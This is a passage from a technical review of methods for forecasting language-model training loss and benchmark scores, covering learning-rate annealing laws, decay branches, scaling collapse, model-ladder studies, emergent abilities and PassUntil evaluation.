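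Each fit holds for one model size, one dataset, one batch size and one peak rate. Tissue's team extended the formula to other sizes by adding the Chinchilla size term and multiplying the last term by N^γ, where N is the number of parameters. They fitted this to smaller models and predicted the curve of one with 1.2 billion parameters. Because γ is positive, larger models gain more from the decay, so applying the drop measured on a small model unchanged to a large one would give too high a forecast of final loss.

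### The Multi-Power Law

The annealing law implies that after a sudden cut in the learning rate, the loss approaches its new level exponentially. Luo and colleagues found that the loss approaches that level more slowly. In one experiment, they trained a model for 8,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 and then cut the rate to 0.00009. They compared it with a run that kept the higher rate, matching points where both runs had the same sum of learning rates. For example, 3,000 steps at the lower rate and 900 steps at the higher rate both add 0.27 to the sum, so they compared step 11,000 of the first run with step 8,900 of the second. The gap in loss grew from zero to about 0.09 and levelled off, and a power law described its growth better than an exponential did.

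Their Multi-Power Law treats a schedule as a long series of small cuts, each with its own delayed effect:

L(t) = L₀ + A × S₁(t)^(−α) − B × Σₖ (rₖ₋₁ − rₖ) × G(rₖ^(−γ) × Sₖ(t))

G(x) = 1 − (C × x + 1)^(−β)

The first two terms match the annealing law, with the warm-up counted in S₁. In the third term, rₖ₋₁ − rₖ is the size of the learning-rate cut at step k, and Sₖ(t) is the sum of the learning rates since then. G starts at zero and rises towards 1, so each cut takes effect gradually. The fit must determine seven constants: L₀, A, B, C, α, β and γ.

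For models of 25, 100 and 400 million parameters, the law was fitted to three runs: two of 24,000 steps, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule, and a 16,000-step run with one sudden cut in the learning rate. In tests on other schedules, including WSD, and on runs of 72,000 steps, its average error was between 0.004 and 0.005 nats. The annealing law, fitted to the same runs, had errors of 0.005 to 0.007 nats. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed the loss by about 0.001 nats, so neither law is far from the best possible accuracy at this scale.

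The Multi-Power Law also needs less compute than fitting only to final losses. Luo and colleagues used two runs of 24,000 steps to predict the loss of a 400-million-parameter model after 128,000 cosine steps. A Chinchilla-style fit to the final losses of six cosine runs, ranging from about 15,000 to 72,000 steps, took about five times the compute and had more than three times the error. The Multi-Power Law was less accurate when the peak learning rate was higher, and its predictions deviated slightly on long runs. Both are problems when applying the law to a frontier model.

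The team also searched for the learning-rate schedule with the lowest predicted loss. It resembled WSD, and in real runs its final loss was more than 0.02 nats lower than cosine's. Two developers with the same model, data and compute could therefore differ by that much in final loss just because they used different schedules.

Neither test quite matches the case of a single unfinished run, because both teams fitted their constants to other runs of the same model that included a decay. While the learning rate is constant in a WSD run, S₂ is zero at every step, so the curve can determine L₀, A and α but not C, which sets the size of the drop in loss during the decay. The third term of the Multi-Power Law has the same problem. The missing constant has to come from smaller models, from a theory that ties it to the others, or from a measurement on the run itself.

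### Laws derived from theory

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, derived a law of this kind mathematically for a much simpler learning problem, in which a model fits a noisy target using a fixed set of features. Up to constant factors, the loss above its irreducible part is

M^(−sβ) + e(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(t − z) × [e(z) + σ²] × g(z) dz

with e(t) = (1 + t)^(−s) and K(t) = (1 + t)^(−(2 − 1/β)). Here M is model size, s describes how easy the task is for the model, β how quickly the features fall in importance, and σ² the noise in the data. Time t is the accumulated learning rate, much like S₁, and g is the learning rate divided by the batch size. The first term is the error from limited size and the second is what the model has yet to learn. The integral adds up the random error from every past batch, and K describes how fast the model forgets it.

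With a constant rate r, batch size B and k steps, the expression reduces to

M^(−sβ) + (r × k)^(−s) + σ² × r/B

At a constant learning rate, the last term does not shrink however long training goes on, so noise keeps the loss higher than it would otherwise be. Lowering the learning rate removes this extra loss, and raising the batch size reduces it, so a forecaster needs to know the plans for both.

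Because the law holds only up to constant factors, a forecaster has to fit it to data before using it to predict a loss value. Li and colleagues used its form to fit and predict the loss curves of language models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters, including mixture-of-experts models. They also showed that the law can be rearranged into a form nearly equivalent to the Multi-Power Law, which gives the latter some justification beyond a good fit.

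Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, started from an upper bound on loss for convex problems, those whose loss surface is a single bowl. Neural networks don't have such a surface, but Bu's team argues that after a short period of training they behave much as if they did. Write Pₖ for the sum of the learning rates from step k to the current step τ, and Qₖ for the sum of their squares. The bound is

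L(τ) ≤ L∞ + D²/(2P₁) + (G²/2) × [Q₁/P₁ + Σₖ rₖ × Qₖ/(Pₖ × Pₖ₊₁)]

where the sum runs over all steps before the current one. In the original theory, D is the distance from the starting point to the best solution and G limits the size of the updates. Bu's team drops those meanings and fits L∞, D and G to the loss curve.

At a constant learning rate, the bound is roughly L∞ + D²/(2rτ) + (rG²/2) × (1 + ln τ), so G affects the shape of the curve even before the rate falls. In principle, a forecaster with only one run could therefore estimate G from the early curve and use it to predict the drop. But the fit would depend on a logarithm that changes very slowly late in a run, so small errors in the curve could produce large errors in G.

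Bu and colleagues did test this, fitting the first half of a run and predicting the second. They used an image classifier and GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on several schedules including WSD. R², the share of the variation in loss that the prediction explains, was at least 0.95 each time. But if the losses in the second half had a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, an R² of 0.95 would still allow a typical error of 0.011 nats, about twice the error of the laws above. For the final loss of complete runs, they report scaling laws that extrapolate up to 80 times in training length and 70 times in model size.

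### Branching off a checkpoint

A developer can also measure the drop directly. It copies a checkpoint from the main run, trains the copy briefly while lowering the learning rate to zero, and measures the copy's loss on held-out text. The main run continues at its peak learning rate.

The decay has to last long enough for the loss to fall. With the annealing-law constants above, a 3,000-step decay from step 30,000 lowers the loss by 0.060. A 300-step decay would lower it by only 0.012, and a forecast based on that reading would badly underrate the model. The best length varies. For WSD runs of 24,000 steps with a 400-million-parameter model, Luo and colleagues got the lowest loss by spending about 6,000 steps on the decay, a larger share than Tissue's team recommends.

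One branch is enough to estimate the missing constant C. In the example, the branch ends with S₁ at 6.3, where the first two terms of the law give 2.784. If the measured loss is 2.728, the decay lowered the loss by 0.056. Dividing this by the S₂ of 0.137 gives C = 0.41, and the forecaster can then apply the formula to the planned schedule, which gives a final loss of 2.672. An error of 0.005 in the branch measurement would change the forecast by only about 0.006.

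With several branches, a forecaster can fit a scaling law to their losses instead of using the annealing law, as if each branch were a separate finished run. Suppose branches after 100, 200 and 400 billion tokens reach losses of 2.30, 2.22 and 2.16. The second doubling lowered the loss by three-quarters as much as the first. If that ratio holds, the loss will be about 2.08 at 1.6 trillion tokens. If the last branch had reached 2.165 instead, the forecast would rise to 2.10, so it helps to have branches from late in the run.

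Branching takes much less compute than training separate models. Tissue and colleagues compared how many training steps each method would need to collect the final losses of 100 runs, ranging from 1,000 to 100,000 steps. Separate cosine runs would take 5.05 million steps. A single run at a constant learning rate, with a decay branch for each length, would take 595,000 steps if the decay made up 10% of each run and 1.09 million if it made up 20%.

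In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) used branches in a real project, training a 2-billion-parameter model on consumer graphics cards. After 439 billion tokens, they continued from the same checkpoint several times, lowering the learning rate over a different number of tokens each time. They compared the results on benchmarks instead of loss, and fitted a curve of average score against cost. The measurements were slow because the decays in the two runs with published accounts lasted 480 and 960 billion tokens, both longer than the training before them.

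### Scaling collapse

A developer that has trained a series of smaller models can also compare the shape of the large run's curve with theirs. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, put the loss curves of models of different sizes on one scale. They measured progress as the fraction x of the run completed, and divided the reducible loss at each point by its value at the end:

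ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L₀) / (L(1) − L₀)

L₀ is the irreducible loss from a scaling law. The curves almost exactly matched, which the researchers call collapse. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the differences between models were smaller than the differences between random seeds of a single model, in some cases for the last half of training. This is partly because dividing each curve by its own final loss cancels much of that run's random variation.

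Collapse follows from the Chinchilla form if the learning rate is constant. Suppose reducible loss is the sum of a data term and a size term, with equal exponents of 0.35. The two terms are then equal at the end of a compute-optimal run. A quarter of the way through, the size term is the same and the data term is 4^0.35 = 1.62 times its final value, so ℓ is (1.62 + 1)/2 = 1.31 for every model size. This works only if every model trains for the same multiple of its compute-optimal length and follows the same learning-rate schedule as a fraction of the run.

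The normalized curves stopped collapsing onto one another when training settings were poor. When Qiu's team used the same learning rate for networks of every width instead of adjusting it, the curves separated even among small networks whose final losses were nearly identical. The team also gave larger chess models more data than was optimal, scaling it as model size to the power 1.2 instead of 1.02. This only slightly worsened the scaling law but clearly shifted the curves, so the curves' shape is a more sensitive test of the settings than the final loss.

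A forecaster can estimate an unfinished run's final loss by taking ℓ from the small models and solving the formula for the final loss. If the small models all had ℓ = 1.5 at the halfway point, and the large run's loss there is 2.06 with an irreducible loss of 1.82, its final loss should be 1.82 + 0.24/1.5 = 1.98. If the small models had ℓ = 1.4 at 60% of the run, the large run's loss at that point should be 2.044. A reading of 2.055 would imply a final loss of 1.988. One such difference could be noise, but an implied final loss that keeps rising would be a reason to look for a fault before the run uses the rest of its compute.

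This use goes beyond what Qiu and colleagues tested, since they compared complete curves. Their transformers had only 10 to 80 million parameters and predicted images and chess moves, not ordinary text.

### How large the tested models were

The table lists the tests in which researchers predicted losses they had not used in the fit.

| Source | Parameters | Fitted to | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
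| Tissue and colleagues | 594 million | Two 20,000-step runs | 60,000-step runs | 0.2% average error |
| Tissue and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Two 30,000-step runs | A 350,000-step WSD run | Close on the published graph |
| Luo and colleagues | 25 to 400 million | Three runs of up to 24,000 steps | Other schedules, up to 72,000 steps | 0.004 to 0.005 nats average error |
| Luo and colleagues | 1 billion | Two 24,000-step runs | 72,000-step runs | Close on the published graph |
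| Bu and colleagues | 124 million | First half of a run | Second half | R² of at least 0.95 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model is the most demanding case. It trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model took around 300 times as much compute, and most of the other tests used far less than the 1.7-billion run. Tissue's team also fitted the annealing law to the published curve of BLOOM, an open 176-billion-parameter model, and Luo's team fitted the Multi-Power Law to the curve of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Both teams fitted the curves after the runs had ended, so neither result was a forecast.

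The tests also ran under good conditions. The researchers controlled the schedule and the data, and nothing unexpected happened partway through.

### What spoils the forecast

None of these formulas has a term for a loss spike. If the loss recovers within a few hundred steps, a forecaster can leave those steps out, and the Huber penalty that Tissue's and Luo's teams use limits the effect of outliers. If the engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint, as the K2 Team did 40 times, the forecaster should delete the abandoned steps from both the loss record and the sum of learning rates. A spike that leads the engineers to change the optimizer or the peak learning rate is more serious, because the constants fitted before it may no longer apply.

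A restart does no harm if training resumes with the same learning rate. But developers who resume a finished or partly decayed model often raise the rate again, and then the loss goes up. In the annealing law, S₂ shrinks as the rate rises. With the constants above, a full decay from the peak lowers the loss by at most 0.411 × 0.0002 × 1,000, or 0.08 nats, and returning to the peak eventually reverses all of that reduction. Someone who saw only the loss might think the run was failing. Tissue and colleagues calculate that a higher restart rate makes the loss rise more at first and fall faster afterwards, while the number of steps spent raising the rate makes little difference to the final loss. Both results agree with earlier experiments.

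A change of data late in training is harder to allow for because it often coincides with the learning-rate decay. The Puro-2B developers changed the data mix, the data order and the learning-rate plan all at once, after 439 billion tokens. Their final recipe put the texts with higher quality scores last, kept the learning rate constant at the very end and averaged six checkpoints. The resulting model matched the benchmark scores that the trend for randomly ordered data predicts for a model costing 2.4 times as much. A forecast made from the earlier recipe would have missed all of that gain. Because the finished model is an average of checkpoints, its loss never appears on the training curve.

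The data mix can also change how much learning-rate decay lowers the loss. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) fits a version of the annealing law to models trained on both text and captioned images, with a decay term that depends on the proportions of the two. As the share of text fell, the decay lowered the loss on captions slightly less, but it offset a substantial part of the increase in text loss caused by having so little text. A decay branch taken before the mix changes could therefore misestimate the drop in loss that decay would produce after the change.

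Finally, the developer may decide to train for longer. With a WSD schedule, this only means postponing the decay. In the worked example, doubling the run to 120,000 steps, with the last 12,000 for the decay, lowers the predicted final loss from 2.672 to 2.630. The curve up to step 54,000 is identical in both cases, so the loss record can't be used to tell which plan the developer will follow. A cosine run is harder to extend because the learning rate may already be low by then, and the developer must either continue slowly or raise it again.

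The original peak learning rate may also be too high for the longer run. In Bu's theory, the best peak is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so after a doubling the original peak is about 1.4 times the best value. By the same formula, the extended run has about 6% more reducible loss than a run planned at that length from the start. This increase is small compared with the gain from the extra training, and a forecaster who knows the new budget can account for it.

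## Turning predicted loss into benchmark scores

To predict a benchmark score from a forecast of final loss, a developer fits another formula, which relates loss to scores in models it has already trained. The loss forecast alone isn't enough because a fall of 0.05 nats might add one point to a score or thirty, depending on the benchmark and on how good the model already is.

### The two-step method

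*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that builds on one Meta used for its Llama 3 models. The method measures loss on the benchmark's correct answers instead of on general text. The model reads each question and then predicts the text of the correct answer. The loss on that text is divided by the answer's length in bytes, and the average over all the questions is the task loss, in bits per byte.

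The first step is to forecast the large model's task loss. The developer trains small models, measures their task losses and fits the Chinchilla formula to them, with separate constants for each benchmark. The second step is to convert the forecast loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k × (L − L₀)))

L is the task loss, L₀ is the loss at the curve's midpoint, and k is the curve's steepness. A weak model has a high loss and scores close to b, roughly what guessing would achieve. As the loss falls, accuracy climbs quickly through the middle of the curve, then levels off for strong models near b + a, which can't exceed 100%.

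The developer has far more data for the S-curve than for the loss formula, because every checkpoint of every small run provides a loss-accuracy pair. Bhagia's team had 16 final losses but about 1,400 pairs. They smoothed the pairs over neighbouring checkpoints and dropped the first tenth of each run. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy, which keeps the fitted curve reasonable when the small models barely beat guessing.

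Checkpoints from the middle of a small run tended to fall on the same curve as finished models. A developer with an unfinished run can therefore measure task loss on branches with a lowered learning rate, extrapolate it to the end of the run, and use the same curve to predict the benchmark score. Bhagia's team had to do something similar for one of the large models in their test. Its training had stopped at 3.9 trillion tokens on a 5-trillion-token schedule, so its learning rate was still too high. They trained it on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the rate, then measured the result.

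### How a small error in loss becomes a large error in score

Suppose an invented benchmark has four answer options, so that guessing scores 25%, and its curve has a slope k of 40 per nat:

accuracy = 25% + 75% / (1 + e^(40 × (L − L₀)))

At the midpoint, L equals L₀, the exponential is 1, and accuracy is 25 + 75/2, or 62.5%. If the forecast loss is L₀ but the model's actual loss is 0.02 nats lower, the exponent is −0.8, e^(−0.8) is 0.449, and accuracy is 25 + 75/1.449, or 76.8%. For a loss of about 2, a 1% error in the loss forecast therefore leaves the actual score about 14 points above the predicted one.

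The table applies this curve to the accuracy of loss forecasts described earlier, assuming a loss of 2 and a forecast at the midpoint.

| Error in loss | In nats | Example of a forecast with this error | Error in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.004 | Marin's 25-billion-parameter model | 3 points |
| 0.7% | 0.014 | Gadre and colleagues' over-trained model | 10 points |
| 4% | 0.080 | Typical of Choshen and colleagues' best fits | 35 points |

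The same error in predicted loss changes the predicted score much less near the ends of the curve. At a loss 0.10 nats above the midpoint, the model scores 26.3%, and an error of 0.02 nats changes that by less than 2 points. The forecast would look very accurate, even though lowering the loss by just 0.10 nats would raise the score to 62.5%.

Errors near the bottom of the curve are also lopsided. Suppose the forecast loss is 0.04 nats above the midpoint, with a prediction interval of 0.04 nats either way. The forecast score is 38%, but its interval runs from 28% to 62.5%, so the model could score about 25 points above the forecast but only 10 below it. A symmetrical range around 38% would hide this. It is better to draw many possible losses from the loss forecast, convert each one to a score using the curve, and report the spread of the scores.

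The slope of 40 is steep, and many real curves are gentler. For the smaller of two large models, Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, missed the task loss by 12% but the accuracy by only 4%.

### The model-ladder study

Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each size on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter. They then used the ladder to predict the benchmark scores of two OLMo 2 models, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. The small models had the same architecture and data mix as the large ones. Training the ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, just under 1% of the compute for the two large models combined.

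The table gives their predicted and actual accuracy, in per cent.

| Benchmark | 7B predicted | 7B actual | 13B predicted | 13B actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next in a scene) | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
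| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The forecasts were within about 2 points on the first four benchmarks but missed by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. The misses of 8 to 11 points on the two ARC benchmarks are several times the actual difference between the 7B and 13B models, so a developer could have learned little from those forecasts about the larger model's gains.

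Both models did better than forecast on six of the eight benchmarks, including the three with the largest misses. On the ARC benchmarks, both steps made the accuracy forecast too low. The forecast task loss was too high, and the S-curve gave too low an accuracy even for the correct loss, because the small models' results did not show how steeply accuracy would rise. Forecasts that are too low could lead a developer using the ladder to miss a dangerous level of ability.

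Some of the error comes from the limited number of test questions, not from scaling. OpenBookQA has only 500, so a model that would get half of all such questions right could score anywhere from about 46% to 54% by luck. MMLU has 14,042, which reduces that range to less than a point either way.

Bhagia's team looked for a way to tell in advance which benchmarks would be hard to predict. For ten benchmarks, they measured how much the task loss varied over the last ten checkpoints of one of the largest small models. Benchmarks with more variation also had larger errors when the team converted the 7B model's actual loss into accuracy, with a correlation of 0.82. But this correlation depends heavily on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, which the team had left out of its main results because scores didn't rise steadily with scale. Without Winogrande, the correlation calculated from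 their published figures is only about 0.33.

Variation between checkpoints also doesn't include the effect of the random seed. The team had only one run of each large model, so these results don't show how much a second run with the same recipe would have differed from the first.

A smaller ladder gave worse forecasts. With the full ladder, the relative error on the 7B model's MMLU score was 1.3%. When the team used only the lowest-compute small models, with 0.1% of the 7B model's compute, the error rose to about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder generally helped more than training the existing ones for longer.

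The team also tried using loss on general web text in place of task loss. This raised the MMLU errors to 2.2% for the 7B model and 5.0% for the 13B, but lowered the ARC-Challenge errors from about 17% to 1.4% and 3.9%. Averaged over all eight benchmarks, the errors were slightly lower with general loss (3.0% for the 7B and 5.4% for the 13B) than with task loss (5.9% and 6.1%). A forecaster who has only a model's general loss is therefore not necessarily worse off, as long as someone has measured the same loss on small models trained with the same recipe.

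A single formula that predicted accuracy directly from model size and data did worse than the two-step method on half the benchmarks for the 7B model. No version was best on every benchmark, and a forecaster has to choose one before seeing the result.

### Sudden gains in ability

The two-step method works only if the small models' scores have started to rise above chance. On some tasks, small models do no better than guessing, while larger ones do well. Researchers call such abilities emergent, and they disagree about whether the models really improve suddenly or the scoring makes steady progress look sudden.

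Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that sudden gains in benchmark scores result from how the benchmarks are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. As the model's chance of getting each token right rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.6% to 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9% (treating the tokens as independent). Steady improvement on each token therefore produces a score that barely moves at first and then rises sharply. If this explains sudden gains, a forecaster can avoid surprises by tracking a smoother measure.

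*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested smoother measures and still found a jump on some benchmarks. The team trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text, and scored them on 12 benchmarks. On eight of these, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the GSM8K mathematics problems and a Chinese counterpart of each), models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of size, and improved as it fell further.

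Du and colleagues still found the threshold when they replaced accuracy on the exam questions with the probability of the correct option. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities (lower is better), started to improve earlier. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. On questions with four options, a model that assigns 100% probability to a random option averages 1.5, while one that assigns 25% to every option gets 0.75.

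A developer that knows the loss threshold for a task can forecast when a run will cross it. But finding the threshold requires training a model past it on the same data. In the experiment, the 28 models with at most 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens stayed close to chance on all four tasks. A forecaster with only those models would have seen flat scores and had no reason to expect a rise at a loss of 2.2. The 2.2 threshold also doesn't carry over to another developer's models, because it depends on the tokenizer and the training text.

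These results seem to conflict with the ladder study, which predicted MMLU scores to within a point from models of at most 1.3 billion parameters. The question format probably explains much of the difference. Bhagia's team scored each answer's text separately and took the one with the lowest loss per byte as the model's choice. The largest of their small models scored about 35% on this test, well above chance. In the more usual format, the model reads all the options and replies with a letter. According to the team, models cannot do this until they have several billion parameters. A developer can therefore sometimes detect some of a model's knowledge earlier by changing the question format, but cannot tell from this when the model will be able to use that knowledge in the harder format.

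*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) follows individual questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks across five model families to find where a predictable loss becomes an unpredictable score. For about 90% of ARC-Challenge questions, the correlation between compute and the log probability of the correct answer was above 0.75. Comparing that answer's probability with those of the wrong options, as multiple-choice scoring does, reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

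For example, a small model might give the correct answer a probability of 2% and the strongest wrong option 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. If a larger model gives them 4% and 5%, the loss on the correct answer falls by 0.69 nats, a big improvement, but the model now chooses the wrong option. Schaeffer and colleagues found that correct and wrong options tend to gain probability together as compute grows, perhaps because larger models are better at recognising what kind of text belongs there. For any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The researchers argue that this variation doesn't cancel out over many questions, because an answer's mark depends on which wrong option is strongest.

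One remedy is to include the wrong options in the task loss. When Bhagia's team did this, the prediction error on MMLU rose from about 1% to about 20%, although several other benchmarks improved. Schaeffer's team suggests forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but did not test whether this is possible. For now, a steady fall in loss on correct answers is good evidence that a model is learning the material, but it doesn't reliably predict when the model's score will jump.

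### Measuring success rates below ordinary tests

A score of zero may also mean that the test is too coarse. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and gets one attempt at each of a few hundred problems, it will almost certainly score zero. A model that succeeds ten times as often will usually score zero too.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a method called PassUntil. The model keeps attempting a problem until it has succeeded r times, where r is 1 or 2, or has made 100,000 attempts. If it took K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K.

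They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. For the series trained on code, they fitted this formula to success rates on HumanEval, the set of programming problems that OpenAI used in its GPT-4 forecast:

success rate = e^(−3.54 × N^(−0.29))

N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives a success rate of about 1 in 18,000 for the smallest model, which is too low for an ordinary test to detect, and 6.4% for a model with 2.4 billion parameters. The formula's form follows from the scaling law for loss. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the negative log of the success rate is the sum of the token losses. If each token's loss shrinks as the same power of model size, the sum does too.

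Hu and colleagues left the 2.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit and predicted its success rate. By fitting a separate curve to each problem, they forecast 5.987% on HumanEval, and the actual rate was 5.990%. They emphasise this result, an error of 0.05% of the actual value, but it was the best of four. The error was 2.9% for the other series of models on HumanEval, 1.7% on a test about dates, and 19% on a test in which models guess films from emoji. The extrapolation was also short. The largest model in the fit had 1.5 billion parameters and, since training tokens grew in proportion to size, used about 40% of the compute of the 2.4-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecasts relied on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

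PassUntil detects improvement earlier than any other method here, because it can measure a success rate of 0.01% doubling with each larger model, long before an ordinary score rises above zero. But it needs a quick and reliable way to check thousands of answers per problem. It is also unsuited to multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, which hides any small improvement.

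Earlier detection doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. Hu's team tried PassUntil on eight tasks in which the model must pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, success rates rose faster than the formula allows, and improvement sped up as models grew. On the other three, the team could not tell whether this happened, because the smallest models sometimes failed in all 100,000 attempts. Each task had only 20 questions, so the exact shapes of the curves are uncertain. If the acceleration is real, a curve fitted to small models will predict that an ability arrives later than it does.

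One proposed explanation for sudden gains is that hard tasks need several steps to all succeed. Hu and colleagues proved that this would have the opposite effect in their framework. If the success rate for each step follows the formula, the rate for the whole task grows more slowly than the formula predicts, because the easy steps improve first and the hardest step then limits the overall rate. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task, and that one that improves quickly with size takes over from one that improves slowly. A formula with two such mechanisms fitted the data better, though they call their test of this idea superficial.

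### Do models with equal loss score alike?

Forecasting a benchmark score from predicted loss assumes that two models with the same loss will score about the same. If that holds, the developer can fit the curve relating loss to score on small models and apply it to a large one. Researchers have found strong evidence for this assumption in some settings and against it in others.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) report the best-known negative result in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They checked whether scores on the 46 tasks that Gadre's team had used followed a curve of the form a × e^(c × L) + b, where L is the loss on held-out text. Scores followed it on only 18 tasks (39%). On the rest, scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

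The 39% figure is the share of tasks that followed one kind of curve, and tasks whose scores stay flat and then jump counted as failures. An S-curve could fit some of those, provided the small models' scores extended to the bend in the curve. The result is compatible with Gadre's accurate forecast of the average over 17 tasks, since the irregularities of single tasks can partly cancel in an average. But it does mean that a developer interested in one ability can't assume its score will be predictable.

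Lourie and colleagues compared results from Gadre's team with another team's on ten shared tasks and found different trends on three of them. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the data from Gadre's team, which used fewer answer options, but improved smoothly in the other team's data. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other team's models showed no trend, but their losses covered too narrow a range to reveal one. A benchmark can therefore look predictable in one laboratory and unpredictable in another even when models learn the same way in both.

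The choice of held-out text also affected how loss related to benchmark scores. Lourie's team compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, which tests question answering in a conversation. The RedPajama models scored higher than the C4 models at the same loss on C4, but lower at the same loss on program code.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) concludes that benchmark accuracy can be predicted directly from training compute, and proposes a law relating the two. If that is right, a forecaster could skip predicting loss and keep errors in that prediction out of the benchmark forecast. But such a law can hold only for a fixed training recipe. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models with the same architecture on different proportions of web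 text, code and mathematics. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of reasoning problems.

Repeating or paraphrasing training data seems to alter the relationship between loss and benchmark accuracy less than switching to different data does. Qin and colleagues compared models trained on each document once with models trained on repeated or paraphrased documents. They plotted average accuracy on five benchmarks against held-out loss, and all the models fell on one curve. This is reassuring for developers who are running out of new text, but the largest model had only 600 million parameters, all the text came from one collection, and averaging five benchmarks can hide differences between them. The result also contrasts with the diffusion language model described earlier, which kept improving on benchmarks while its held-out loss got worse.

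Ge and colleagues suggest why models with the same loss can differ in ability. Average loss gives every token the same weight, but most tokens test little more than grammar and common phrases. Suppose a tenth of the tokens in a text require some reasoning. One model has a loss of 3.8 on those tokens and 1.8 on the rest, and another has 2.9 and 1.9. Both average 2.0, but the second is much better on the tokens that resemble what a reasoning benchmark would test.

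To fix this, they learned a weight for each token. They measured the losses of over 50 open models on 550 benchmark examples and searched for the weights that best linked those losses to benchmark scores. In a puzzle about people swapping balls, tokens that the model had to work out from earlier sentences received large weights. They then predicted the scores of larger models from the same families. The table gives the typical error in points, calculated as the square root of the published mean squared errors.

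| Benchmark | Weighted loss | Average loss | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 15 | 18 |
| BBH | 5 | 24 | 29 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 27 | 31 |
| HellaSwag | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 6 | 16 | 19 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 6 | 16 | 19 |

Loss on correct answers, the central measure in the two-step method, did worst on every benchmark. Ge's team thinks it is too sensitive to the kind of text a model trained on. It can work well within one model family, as it did in the ladder study, and still be a bad way to compare families.

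The weights improved the forecasts on five of the six benchmarks. However, a developer can learn them only from models whose scores on the benchmark are already known, so they can't help forecast an ability that no model has yet shown. The team also reports errors of only about one point when predicting scores during its own training runs, but this test was easier because the team had included early checkpoints from those runs when learning the weights.

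The next table compares what the models had in common with how well one curve fitted them.

| Study | Models had in common | Models differed in | Did one curve fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Training text, tokenizer, architecture | Size, number of tokens | Yes, on 12 benchmarks |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Data mix, architecture | Size, number of tokens | To within about 3% on four of eight benchmarks |
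| Qin and colleagues | Source of text, architecture | Size, repetition, paraphrasing | Yes, for an average of five benchmarks |
| Lourie and colleagues | Held-out text | Training text | Often not, and the better training text depended on the held-out text |
| Ge and colleagues | Held-out text | Developer, training text, tokenizer | No, with errors of 15 points or more on five of six benchmarks |

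A single curve from loss to benchmark score generally fits models trained on the same text, but often fails when the text changes. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) draw on a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues for their working assumption that models with the same training data and equal loss have equal abilities, even if nobody could have predicted those abilities. Lourie can therefore treat loss as a guide to ability and also report that most tasks scale irregularly, because a curve can be the same for every model in a family and still bend at a loss that no existing model has reached.

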